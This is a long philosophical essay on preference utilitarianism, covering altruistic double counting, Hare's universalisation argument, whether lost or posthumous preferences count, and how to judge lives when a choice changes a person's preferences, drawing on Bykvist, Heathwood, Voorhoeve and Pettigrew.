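Gandhi prefers the first plan, by 14 to 13. We also choose the first plan if we count only preferences about people's own lives. If we add Gandhi's concern for the bully, the bully's figures enter the sum twice and we choose the second plan, so counting Gandhi's altruism gives him the outcome he likes less.

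The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously*. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose people who never swim want the town to build a pool because they admire swimmers. If their preferences count, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as his own. Dworkin would leave out the external preferences, which also removes the loops between Romeo and Juliet, since only their preferences about spaghetti are left.

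Harsanyi's narrower rule against malicious preferences does not help here, because the preferences that cause double counting and loops are benevolent ones.

Mark Overvold proposed a similar restriction for theories of well-being, under which only desires that involve oneself would count, arguing that self-sacrifice would otherwise be impossible. In his example, a father with little money kills himself and makes it look like an accident, so that his life insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. If the life he prefers is by definition the best one for him, he has sacrificed nothing. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that a desire theory should compare how well each life would satisfy the desires the father has during it, rather than which life he prefers. A long and fairly happy life may then be better for him than the short one he chooses, even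 if every desire counts.

Heathwood also thinks that Overvold's restriction excludes too much. If someone wants his team to win tonight more than anything else, and it wins, a desire theorist can hardly deny that something went well for him. The problem is worse for a utilitarian who ranks whole outcomes. If Ana has moved to another continent, her preference for the orchard's survival is not about her own life, so a strict version of the rule excludes it. It also excludes the wish that the rhinoceros survive. Altruists also don't always want what others want for themselves. Gandhi may want the bully to achieve spiritual salvation, in which the bully has no interest. Excluding this wish does not prevent double counting, because nobody else has it. It just means that Gandhi's preferences count only in part while the bully's count in full.

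Another way to ensure that there is something to satisfy is to count the preferences people have before they take other people's into account. Suppose a woman rates one plan 3 and another 6, while her neighbour rates them 10 and 5. She becomes a preference utilitarian and adopts the averages, 6.5 and 5.5. Averaging her new ratings with his gives 8.25 and 5.25. If she keeps adjusting and he never does, her ratings approach his 10 and 5, and her original view ends up with no influence. To prevent this, we have to keep counting her 3 and 6, although they no longer describe what anybody prefers.

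If both adjust at once, they meet at 6.5 and 5.5 and stay there. They still have definite preferences about the plans, because each has taken on the other's preference for the plans themselves. The earlier objection assumed a different kind of benevolence, in which each person prefers only that the other's preferences be satisfied. It therefore applies if everyone is the detached spectator of the satisfaction view, but not if everyone is a participant who shares other people's aims.

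### Hare's argument and its gap

Hare thought that moral reasoning makes everyone a participant. Rabinowicz examines his argument with the example of a professor who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary. They are already waiting, but the weather is beautiful and the professor would rather cycle to the office than drive. His preference for cycling has strength 4, while John's preference against it has strength 3 and Mary's has strength 2. Preference utilitarianism implies that he should drive, since the net preference for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.

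Hare required moral judgements to hold whichever role one occupies, so the professor cannot judge that he ought to cycle until he has imagined being John, with John's impatience as well as John's place in the corridor. Hare held that anyone who fully knows what they would prefer in an imagined situation must now have an equally strong preference about what should happen in it. The professor therefore acquires a preference of strength 3 against cycling in the situation where he is John, and one of strength 2 in the situation where he is Mary. According to Hare, this turns a conflict between three people into a conflict among the professor's own preferences, which he can settle as he would any other.

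Rabinowicz doubts that people must always acquire such preferences. If I imagine being a sadist, I know I would want to cause pain, but I don't now want pain to occur in that situation. But the students' wishes are reasonable, so the example avoids this difficulty.

G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson had already pointed out the gap, which comes at the next step. The professor's three preferences are about different situations. He wants to cycle in the actual one and not to cycle in two imaginary ones. If he cycles to work today, he satisfies the first preference and does not frustrate the others, so he has no conflict to settle.

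Hare's requirement that the judgement be the same for all three situations might create a conflict. Hare suggests extending one preference to the other situations and checking whether it still outweighs the preferences there. With only John waiting, this gives the utilitarian answer, because 4 is greater than 3. With both students waiting, it does not, because the professor's preference of 4 outweighs John's 3 in one situation and Mary's 2 in the other, and the students' preferences are never added together. Persson proposed that the professor pretend not to know which of the three people he is, which would make driving the better choice. But Hare wanted moral conclusions to follow from full information.

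Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed another repair, in which the professor changes his preferences as little as possible to make them uniform. His preferences about the three situations are (4, −3, −2), and he needs a set of the form (x, x, x). If we measure the change by adding the squares of the three differences, the smallest change is to the average, x = −1/3, so he should drive. But if we add the differences without squaring them, ignoring signs, the smallest change is to the middle value, which can give a different result. If the original preferences were (6, −1, −2), the average would be 1 and he should cycle, but the middle value would be −1 and he should drive. Rabinowicz finds it puzzling that squaring is needed to reach the utilitarian answer, because it gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share.

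Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz that the professor extend all three preferences at once. The professor would then have reasons of strength 4, −3 and −2 in every situation, which sum to −1. This is closer to Hare's idea of turning a conflict between people into a conflict within one person. But before reaching any overall judgement, the professor would have to treat each preference as a moral reason that applies everywhere, and Rabinowicz does not know what would justify that.

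Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap to fill. In his view, someone who imagines being John imagines the same situation from John's perspective, not a different situation, so the three preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it undermines an earlier step in the argument. The professor was supposed to take on John's preference out of concern for himself in John's position. If he is only imagining the world as John sees it, the person waiting in the corridor is John, not the professor, so self-concern gives the professor no reason to adopt John's preference.

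If one of the repairs works, the students can follow the same reasoning as the professor, and all three will have a preference against cycling. They would then have something definite to prefer even if everyone thought morally all the time. But the strength of the preference depends on the repair. With averaging, it stays at −1/3 however often they repeat the reasoning. With Elstein's method, it is −1 after one round, −3 after two and −9 after three, because each person adds up preferences that already include everyone else's. They prefer driving after every round, but after enough rounds the three of them would outweigh any given number of people who had gone through the reasoning only once.

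## Whether a preference counts once it, its holder or its object is gone

In Hare's example, the students still want the professor to drive when he decides how to travel. Other preferences don't last until someone can act on them. Ana may lose interest in the orchard a year before the town decides about it, or die still wanting it to survive. People also have preferences about things that do not exist, as when a woman hopes to meet a friend and doesn't know that he has died. The formula leaves open whether the preferences in these last three cases count.

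### Preferences that people have given up

Richard Brandt thought that this gap ruined the theory. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, quotes a passage in which Brandt imagines that his six-year-old son wants to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt argued that nobody planning for the boy's lifetime well-being would give this wish any weight, and that we also ignore our own past desires. He concluded that the idea of maximising the satisfaction of all the desires a person has over a lifetime is unintelligible.

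A preference utilitarian can probably deal with the roller coaster case, since the boy knows little about being fifty and wants the ride because he expects to enjoy it. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives a harder case. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling but would now quite like him to sell. Suppose her old preference had strength 8 and her new one has strength 3. If both count, keeping the house scores 8 − 3 = 5 and selling it scores −5, so Tom should keep it even though his sister now wants him to sell.

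He could avoid this by never counting past preferences. One argument is that a past preference no longer exists, so it can't stand in any relation to the present and can't be satisfied now. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that a preference is satisfied if the thing preferred happens when it was meant to happen. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then he has become too selfish to want to. If he gives the money, he satisfies his earlier preference. Another argument is that satisfaction has value only through the pleasure it brings, and satisfying a lost preference brings none. But this also excludes a father's present wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever knows. And if pleasure is what matters, it is hard to see why pleasure from other sources should have no value.

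Perhaps only some past preferences count. Derek Parfit pointed out that some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. The boy may want the ride at fifty only if he still wants it then. If he no longer does, his wish is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Rønnow-Rasmussen agrees that such preferences exist but suspects they are rare, because few people want anything so complicated. Someone who seems to have dropped a preference may still have it in a weaker form. In any case, Tom's sister may have wanted the family to keep the house whatever she came to think later.

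Giving past preferences less weight needs a justification, and Rønnow-Rasmussen finds none. He considers the view that they count only when they don't compete with present ones, but objects that a thing's intrinsic value can't depend on what it happens to compete with. A utilitarian who gave up that strict idea of intrinsic value would still have to accept that a present whim of strength 1 could cancel a preference of strength 8 that someone had held for twenty years. Rønnow-Rasmussen tentatively suggests treating the satisfaction of each preference as a separate kind of value and judging each case on its merits. He admits that a utilitarian can't easily adopt this, because she needs a common measure.

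In "The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences" (2003), Krister Bykvist proposed a more principled reason for leaving out past preferences. According to Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Bykvist holds that a preference counts only if it exists at the same time as its object. This condition excludes the sister's old preference without treating the past as special, because it also excludes a preference that someone will form next year about what happens today.

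### The wishes of the dead

Bykvist's requirement also excludes everything people wanted to happen after their deaths. Yet most people think we should carry out wills, and Choo (2025) adds in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* that people commonly believe we should not take organs from someone who had objected to donating them.

Unlike the dead, Tom's sister changed her mind. A utilitarian could therefore say that a preference keeps counting until its holder gives it up. This fits one of two ways Rønnow-Rasmussen describes conditional preferences. Ana might want the orchard kept next year provided she still wants it then, or provided she has not acquired a conflicting preference. If she dies, only the first condition fails. People who make wills presumably have something like the second in mind.

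Munch, in *What We Owe Past Selves*, argues in the opposite direction, that if we should respect the privacy of dead people, we sometimes ought to respect the privacy of our past selves. This is persuasive when a woman has merely forgotten that she once wanted her diary kept secret, because forgetting isn't changing one's mind, but less so if she has thought about it and decided to publish.

If the preferences of the dead count, they can outweigh those of the living, because there are so many dead people. Suppose that 1,000 former residents of Ana's town died wanting the orchard cut down, each with strength 1. The preferences of the living give keeping it a score of 2, so adding those of the dead brings the total to 2 − 1,000 = −998. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a more extreme choice between two worlds. In one, living beings have the experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but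 the things they wanted still exist. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, a utilitarian who counts their preferences in full has to choose the world where no one is alive.

She might give the dead less weight, but Dorsey quotes an argument by Parfit against this. Suppose a parent wants his efforts for his children to succeed, but they fail. Many desire theorists think this is bad for him even if he is in exile and never finds out. If his ignorance makes no difference, his death shouldn't either, because all it does is ensure that he never finds out. So anyone who counts Ana's preference in full while she is abroad and hears nothing of the orchard needs a reason other than her ignorance to discount it once she is dead.

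It may be better to explain our duties to the dead in some other way. Choo mentions Dorsey's proposal, which appeals to reasons of friendship. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *what we owe the past* sees mainly instrumental reasons, for example that societies probably run more smoothly if people can expect others to respect their wishes after they die. A utilitarian can accept the instrumental reasons and carry out wills without counting any past preferences. But those reasons apply only to wishes that other people know about. If Ana never told anyone what she wanted, ignoring her wish makes nobody less confident that their own will be respected. Someone who thinks her secret wish still matters has to count it directly, along with the wishes of the 1,000 former residents.

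### When a satisfied preference benefits someone

Dates also matter to philosophers of well-being because people are well or badly off at particular times. In Dorsey's main example, a man wants in January 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, but circumstances force him to climb it anyway. If the climb benefits him, it is unclear whether it does so in 2010 or in 2012.

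Heathwood, who like Bykvist requires a preference and its object to exist at the same time, would answer that it doesn't benefit him at all. He calls this view concurrentism. Choo compares it with five rivals, using preferences that never coincide with their objects:

| View | She wants it only after it has happened | She stops wanting it before it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrentism | No benefit | No benefit |
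| Time of desire | Benefit when she wants it | Benefit when she wanted it |
| Time of object | Benefit when it happened | Benefit when it happens |
| Later time | Benefit when she wants it | Benefit when it happens |
| Fusion | Benefit at the two times taken together | Benefit at the two times taken together |
| Choo's view | Benefit when she wants it | No benefit |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare over all times gets the same total from each of the four middle views, provided they assign each satisfied preference the same value. She cares only whether a lost preference counts at all, and it does on every view except concurrentism and Choo's.

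Dorsey defends the time-of-desire view. If the climb benefited the man in 2012, it would be good for him at a time when he hates it, and people adopt desire theories largely to avoid such results. Concurrentism avoids them too, but it excludes any wish for the future that a person has lost by the time it comes true. Dorsey also thinks concurrentism treats time and space inconsistently. Desire theorists accept that a faraway event can benefit someone who never experiences it, so he sees no reason why an event in the distant future can't do the same. Bradley replies that we speak of being well off at a time but not at a place, which may explain why only distance in time matters. Choo answers that whether something can benefit a person is a separate question from when it does.

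Dorsey's view also has odd consequences. Suppose that yesterday I strongly wanted to play the organ today, but today I would slightly rather not. Playing would benefit me yesterday more than it would harm me today, so it seems I should play. Dorsey replies that this follows only if prudence tells us to maximise welfare over our whole lives, including the past. Imagine that hedonism is true and time travel is possible. I could read a book of knock-knock jokes tomorrow, or send it back to my twelve-year-old self, who would laugh harder. If I should care more about my future than my past, I should keep the book, even though sending it back would add more pleasure to my life. Caring more about the future would also explain why I need not play the organ.

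Utilitarians cannot use this defence, because they count welfare equally whenever it occurs. On Dorsey's view, if Tom keeps the house, he benefits his sister during the years when she wanted him to keep it. Utilitarians who accept this view must therefore count that benefit, so they still face the original problem.

Choo also reports Donald Bruckner's defence of the time-of-desire view. If Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and will be, then it is already true in 2025 that she will get what she wants. Bruckner compares this with a shooting, which counts as a killing only if the victim later dies. Choo objects that we could then say Eve's desire was satisfied in 1999, since it was already true that she would have the desire and get what she wanted.

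Choo treats desires about the past differently from desires about the future. Helen, at fifty, takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well as a student, when she didn't care how well she sang. Choo thinks that if she did sing well then, this is good for her now. Gary, at twenty-one, wants to live in Japan. By thirty he has lost interest, and his company sends him there. Choo thinks this does him no good at any time. He supports both verdicts with the principles that a person benefits only while she has the relevant desire, and only once every condition for the benefit has been met. Helen meets both requirements at fifty. Gary never meets both at once, because he loses the desire before he gets to Japan. Choo concedes that not everyone he has asked shares both reactions. A utilitarian who agrees with him can ignore the sister's old preference and the wishes of the dead, but still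 has to count people's wishes about what has already happened.

### Fleeting and long-standing preferences

Even a preference that still exists when its object comes about may have changed in strength by then. Mariqueo-Russell criticizes the version of concurrentism on which a desire counts at the strength it has when it is satisfied or frustrated. Suppose a driver wants to shout at another motorist for ten minutes, with strength 9, and does so. She has also wanted to finish writing a book for five years, with an average strength of 5, but by the last page she is tired and the strength has fallen to 3. On this version, shouting is worth 9 to her and finishing the book only 3. If she had finished earlier, when the strength was 6, finishing would have been worth twice as much.

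Heathwood suggested treating a desire that changes in strength as a series of very short desires. Mariqueo-Russell replies that if each lasts a second, someone who wants to play football for ninety minutes has 5,400 satisfied desires, while someone who wants to reach the top of Everest has one.

Mariqueo-Russell's remedy is to take a desire's average strength and increase it according to how long the person has the desire. Simply multiplying strength by duration would give duration too much weight. Five years contain 262,800 periods of ten minutes, so the book would score 5 × 262,800 = 1,314,000 and shouting would score 9. He therefore lets each further period add less than the one before, perhaps until it adds nothing. If five years multiplies a desire's average strength by 4 and ten minutes multiplies it by 1, the book scores 20 and shouting scores 9.

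One objection is that people could then make a satisfaction more valuable by delaying it. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) accepts this for some ambitions, such as climbing Everest before one dies. Waiting to drink when thirsty is different, because the discomfort frustrates other desires. Mariqueo-Russell adds that the remedy gives people a reason to drop hopeless desires quickly and to keep long-standing ones they can achieve.

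The remedy does not settle whether lost preferences count, and Mariqueo-Russell stays neutral on this. If they do count, Tom's problem gets worse. If his sister opposed the sale for twenty years and then favoured it for two weeks, her old preference might count for 8 × 4 = 32 and her new one for only 3. Requiring a preference and its object to exist at the same time removes the 32. But the past still matters to some extent, because the average includes strengths that a preference no longer has.

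### A god who does not exist and a friend who has died

Unlike Ana and Tom's sister, some people want things that are impossible. Suppose a pilgrim wants to please his god, but no such god exists, and a woman wants to have dinner with an old friend, not knowing that he died last year. By the usual definition, both preferences are frustrated, because what each person wants does not happen. If each preference has strength 10, each contributes −10.

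This makes no difference to most choices, because the −10 appears in every outcome. But it matters if someone could remove the preference. If lost preferences don't count, persuading the pilgrim that there is no god might raise the total by 10, but that seems a strange reason to do it.

Perhaps the pilgrim's preference is void. Mariqueo-Russell describes a proposal by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that a desire is cancelled, and so neither fulfilled nor frustrated, if it is conditional on something that turns out to be false. One way to check whether a desire is conditional is to ask how the person would react to learning that the condition is false. Someone who wants an umbrella if it rains loses nothing when the day stays dry. The woman, however, would grieve that she will never see her friend again, so her preference is better described as frustrated. The pilgrim's case depends on what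 he wants. His preference is void if he only wants to avoid offending any god there may be, but frustrated if he wants there to be a god who is pleased with him.

A utilitarian who counts idealised preferences would ask what each of them would want if they knew the facts. The woman might want to visit her friend's grave or help his widow. This is a sensible guide to what other people should do for her, but it can fail to count her loss. If her informed preference to visit the grave also has strength 10, and she visits it, the outcome scores as highly as the dinner would have. She would probably still wish that he were alive, so knowing the facts would leave her with a frustrated preference after all. The pilgrim's case is harder because many of his other preferences may depend on his faith, which makes it unclear which of them to keep when idealising. The same problem arises for AI systems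 whose model of the world no longer contains the thing they were built to value.

### When believing is enough

The pilgrim himself may be perfectly content, because he believes that he has pleased his god. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends a theory on which that is enough for him to benefit. A person benefits whenever she wants something to be true for its own sake and believes at the same time that it is true. The benefit equals the strength of the desire, and she loses the same amount if she believes it is false.

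Heathwood imagines wanting all his life to hear rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, then coming to prefer easy listening a week before. This theory implies that his friends should play easy listening. It also implies that believing he would get rock and roll was good for him during the years he wanted it. On this theory, nothing that happens after people die can affect their welfare, though it is good for them to believe while alive that others will respect their wishes. Any duty to carry out those wishes must therefore rest on something other than the dead person's welfare. The pilgrim's preference contributes 10, and so does the woman's for as long as she believes the dinner will take place.

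Heathwood argues that this theory is a form of hedonism. On his account, being pleased that something is so just is wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. He considers two apparent counterexamples. He once wanted a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, got it, and hated it. But he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so the desire and the belief never overlapped. Another time, his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, and he enjoyed it without having wanted it beforehand. But he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them. If he is right about pleasure, a desire theory that requires belief is the same theory as a hedonism that counts being pleased about things, not just pleasant sensations.

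This is a serious drawback for a preference utilitarian. If the town fells the orchard while Ana is abroad and she believes it is still standing, her preference contributes 10 on this view instead of −10. Harsanyi's objection to hedonism, that people would not settle for an illusion, applies here too. Heathwood replies that a deceived person's life can be high in welfare but poor in other respects, such as dignity or achievement. He also allows that either theory could give more weight to true beliefs. Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* requires that the person actually get what she wants and be aware of getting it. Satisfaction based on deception therefore doesn't count, but neither does Ana's preference if the orchard survives and she never hears about it.

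### Singer's move to hedonism

Peter Singer gave up preference utilitarianism more because his view of the foundations of ethics changed than because of the problem of lost preferences. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend the hedonistic utilitarianism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Singer had earlier followed Hare in treating moral judgements as prescriptions rather than as statements of objective truths. If there are no such truths, preferences are a natural starting point for ethics. But he came to believe, partly because of Parfit's work, that some things give us reasons regardless of what we want. A man who doesn't care about agony that will occur on a future Tuesday still has a reason to avoid it. If reasons don't depend on desires, the fact that someone wants a thing doesn't by itself show that getting it is good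 for her.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Sidgwick that only states of consciousness are good in themselves, and they conclude that the ultimate good is pleasure, by which they mean feelings that people find desirable while having them. They recognise that most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, but they suspect that this partly reflects an attachment to the way things already are.

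Their argument will not persuade someone who, like Harsanyi, makes each person's own preferences the final test of what is good for her. Even someone who accepts that there are objective reasons could hold that friendship or knowledge, as well as pleasure, is good. But the case of Tom's house is easy for a hedonist, because his sister's old preference matters only if selling would still upset her or somebody else.

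## Which preferences set the standard when a choice will change them

Some choices change people's preferences, including those of the person choosing. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, describes someone who is considering marriage. She knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. Perhaps marriage will give her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage can't live up to, while single life will leave her less exacting. If her preferences determine which life is better for her, it is unclear which preferences should count.

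The person considering marriage will wish she had chosen differently whatever she does, but a philosopher choosing between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden might know that he will come to prefer whichever life he picks, and so will end up content with his choice.

### Two principles that conflict

Suppose Ana is single and considering marriage. In the illustrative numbers below, a positive value means she favours a life as a whole, a negative value means she is against it, and zero means she is indifferent.

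| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 7 | 3 |

Ana's present ratings are those in the bottom row, and by them she should marry, by 7 to 3. If we judge instead by the preferences she will have after choosing, the verdict depends on what she does. If she marries, she will prefer single life by 6 to 4, and if she stays single, she will prefer married life by 7 to 3. We could also compare the ratings she gives each life while living it, which are 4 for married life and 3 for single life. By that standard she should marry, but only narrowly.

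Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper, because two attractive principles contradict each other. He calls them World-Bound Well-Being and Comparative Endorsement:

- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it.
- **Comparative Endorsement:** one life is better for a person than another only if she would prefer it while living at least one of the two.

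The ratings in the table are consistent with both. But suppose Ana's ratings were these, which are Bykvist's own numbers applied to marriage:

| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 6 | 8 |
| If she stays single | −2 | 0 |

The contradiction then follows in four steps:

1. If Ana marries, she favours married life, so by World-Bound Well-Being it is good for her.
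2. If she stays single, she is indifferent to single life, so it is not good for her.
3. A life that is good for her is better for her than one that is not, so married life is better.
4. She prefers single life if she marries (8 to 6) and also if she stays single (0 to −2). By Comparative Endorsement, married life is not better.

The argument relies only on the order of the ratings in each row and on whether they are above zero, so we don't have to compare the strength of a married woman's wishes with that of a single woman's.

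An earlier version, in Bykvist (2007), *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, used Dominance, the principle that if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she was living, the preferred life is better for her. In this example, Dominance implies that single life is better. Comparative Endorsement implies only that married life is not better, but this still leads to the contradiction, so rejecting Dominance is not enough to avoid it.

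Bykvist rejects Comparative Endorsement. Suppose Ana would rate both single life and married life at −20 if she stayed single, and both at 20 if she married. She would never prefer either life, so Comparative Endorsement implies that neither is better for her. Yet she would hate her life if she stayed single and love it if she married.

He concludes that we should compare how a person would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how she would feel in one life about another. A life can then be better for someone even if she would not prefer it while living it. In the first table, married life is better for Ana, by 4 to 3, although she would rather be single if she were married.

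Bykvist argues that we don't need to subtract a penalty for her regret at having married, because the 4 is her rating of her life as a whole, including any regret she feels. Suppose we did subtract a penalty, equal to the gap between her rating of the life she leads and her rating of the best alternative. Married life would then score 4 − 2 = 2 and single life 3 − 4 = −1, so single life would be bad for her although she favours it while living it. If as a married woman she also dreamed of an unattainable life that she rated at 100, married life would score 4 − 96 = −92.

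### Some ways to avoid choosing between standpoints

Bykvist thinks that full information would resolve the conflict between Ana's preferences if she wants to marry only on condition that she will go on wanting to be married. If she knew that she would stop wanting it after the wedding, she might no longer want to marry now. The conflict would remain if she believed that marriage is sacred, because she would not think its value depends on how she will feel. Ideal preferences could instead be defined as those that match objective values. Her preferences would then agree, but they would no longer determine what was good for her.

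Another proposal is to follow a person's actual preferences, meaning the ones they end up with. The fiddler's life is then better for the philosopher if he moves to Sweden and worse if he moves to Oxford, so he can't use the standard to choose between them without already knowing which he will choose. We could require a choice that the person will approve of afterwards, but the philosopher would approve of either choice and Ana would approve of neither.

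Rabinowicz's version of the object view avoids this shifting by holding fixed the preferences people have in the actual world. Bykvist objects that, if a person could have become very different, we would be using her actual values to judge a life in which she would not have held them.

We might also add up every rating of each life, whichever version of Ana gives it. Married life then scores 4 + 7 = 11 and single life 6 + 3 = 9. But suppose she could also enter a convent, where she would rate married life at 5 and single life outside the convent at 50. Single life would then lead by 59 to 16, even if she had no intention of entering the convent. Bykvist sees no reason why the attitudes she would have there should affect the comparison of the other two lives, if those attitudes are no better informed or more rational than her others.

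This objection is also relevant to the dispute between the satisfaction view and the object view. In his thesis, *Changing preferences*, Bykvist distinguishes theories that assess an outcome only by the preferences in it from theories that also use preferences outside it. He links the second kind to the object view, and argues that such theories have implausible implications when preferences change and can't take a consequentialist form. If he is right, a preference utilitarian has a good reason to choose the satisfaction view.

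### Whether the ratings share a scale

Bykvist's recommendation that Ana marry depends on the 4 she would give married life if married being higher than the 3 she would give single life if single. Suppose we double the ratings she gives as a single woman, to 14 and 6. Her preferences stay the same, even between gambles, but single life now has the higher rating, 6 to 4. So we need some reason to think that the original ratings are on the same scale.

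A common method scores the best life a person can have as 1 and the worst as 0, by her own preferences. If we apply this to the two lives in Ana's table, each version of her gives 0 to the life she is living, so the lives tie. If we include more lives, the result depends on the best and worst of them. The method also treats someone who cares passionately about how she lives the same as someone who hardly cares.

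Bykvist points out that people often compare strengths of feeling, as when they say that one man loves his wife more than another loves his. He also suggests measuring how much Ana favours a life by how strongly she prefers it to something she is indifferent to. That reduces the problem to comparing the strengths of preferences, which his opponents usually have to do too. Without a common scale, he can still say that a life she would favour is better than one she would dislike, but he can't rank two lives she would favour, such as those in the first table.

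### An artist who could become a banker

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes a struggling artist who cares which preferences he will have. The artist can go to art school and keep his artistic values, or go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. He thinks a life devoted to art is superior and doesn't want to lose his appreciation of it.

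Voorhoeve measures how well each life satisfies the artist's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. Being a successful artist scores 1, and being a struggling artist with a banker's values scores 0. The artist is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives a score of 0.3 to the life of a successful banker with a banker's values, but he would give it 1 if he became that banker.

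If we judge each life by the values he holds while living it, the banker's life scores 1 and the artist's 0.8, so becoming a banker is an improvement. Voorhoeve objects that this gives no weight to the artist's present interest in what kind of person he becomes. If we judge both lives by his present values, the banker's life scores 0.3 and the artist's 0.8, so becoming a banker makes him worse off. But once he is a banker, we would have to say that turning him back into a struggling artist would benefit him, even though he no longer holds the values that support this claim.

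A compromise could weight each set of values by how long he holds it. Suppose he has an artist's values for 30 years and then a banker's for 10. A banker's life scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. An artist's life scores at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if it rates zero by his banker's values. In Voorhoeve's example, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for the banker although he saw no value in them.

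Some changes of taste don't cause this trouble because the person keeps the same standard for judging tastes, whereas the artist and the banker have no such standard in common. For example, a hedonist who books a fish restaurant for her birthday and then comes to prefer steak still ranks dinners by how much pleasure they give her. Her view of which tastes are worth having has not changed, so she can use it to decide which dinner is better.

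Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a different measure of welfare, such as a list of goods that people with different values recognise, including health, leisure, family life and the means to develop the values one wants. Such a list gives a stable standard that favours neither the artist nor the banker. He proposes this measure for questions of justice, where a state needs a public measure. A preference utilitarian who adopted it would have to give up the claim that preferences determine what is good. The goods on the list also need weights, which the artist and the banker would probably set differently.

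### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from his long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He currently values time with friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. He treats a person as a collective of selves, each of which is the person at a particular time with the values he has then. On this view, a decision is something like a group's decision.

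On his view, the utility of an outcome *o* is a weighted sum of the utilities that the different selves assign to it:

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

The weights add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, using his present beliefs about how likely each outcome is. This method sums over one person's selves in the way that Harsanyi summed over the members of a society.

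Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows how much depends on the weights. She has offers to become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation suits her present values and policing does not, but if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more. Policing would then suit her slightly better than conservation would have suited her as she is. Suppose she would rate conservation at 7 throughout, and that she rates policing at 2 now but would rate it at 8 once in the job. If her present self has weight w, and we count only the selves she would have in each outcome, policing scores

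2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

Conservation scores 7 whatever the weights, so policing is better only if w is less than 1/6. On Bykvist's standard, policing scores 8 and conservation 7, so policing is better, even though her present preferences clearly favour conservation.

Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to setting the weights. He discusses what past selves can claim, whether to discount future selves, and whether selves with values closer to our own should count for more. But if each self favours itself, the verdict can change after the choice. If Aneri gives her present self a weight of 0.5, policing scores 5 and she should turn it down. If she joins anyway and later gives her police officer self a weight of 0.9, policing scores 0.2 + 7.2 = 7.4, and she will judge that she was right to join.

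Fixed weights would prevent this. A utilitarian might weight every year of a life equally, since she counts satisfaction equally whenever it occurs. If Aneri's present values last one more year and her new ones last 39, her present self has a weight of 1/40 and policing scores 7.85, close to the 8 it gets on Bykvist's standard. This removes the bias towards the present but leaves Aneri with almost no say over what kind of person she becomes, which is what Voorhoeve objected to.

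The weights are also hard to separate from the scale. Doubling all of one self's ratings affects the choice in the same way as doubling its weight. Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale, some of which assume that certain values, or the distances between them, stay fixed while others change. This assumption seems reasonable for Aneri, who may always care about her family to the same degree. It is less helpful for someone whose religious conversion changes nearly everything she values.

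Even a strong later preference can be poor evidence that a choice was right. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap it for the healthy child she could have had. Her later gladness is no reason to conceive now, because she would have loved the other child too. On Bykvist's standard, Deborah's two possible lives may be equally good for her. A utilitarian can still say she should wait, mainly because of how the illness would affect the child.

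### Choices whose outcomes a person cannot imagine

So far we have assumed that people know how they will rate their later lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul denies that they know this when making some important choices. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and some change people's values. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul argues that before having a child, someone can't imagine what it will be like, so she can't tell how much she will value it.

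One response is that she can treat her future ratings like any other uncertain fact. Suppose surveys suggest that people like her have a 70 per cent chance of rating parenthood at 10 and a 30 per cent chance of rating it at −2. Her expected rating is 7 − 0.6 = 6.4, so if she would rate a childless life at 5, she should have a child. Paul thinks it would be inauthentic to decide such a personal matter by statistics about other people. She suggests that people could instead ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

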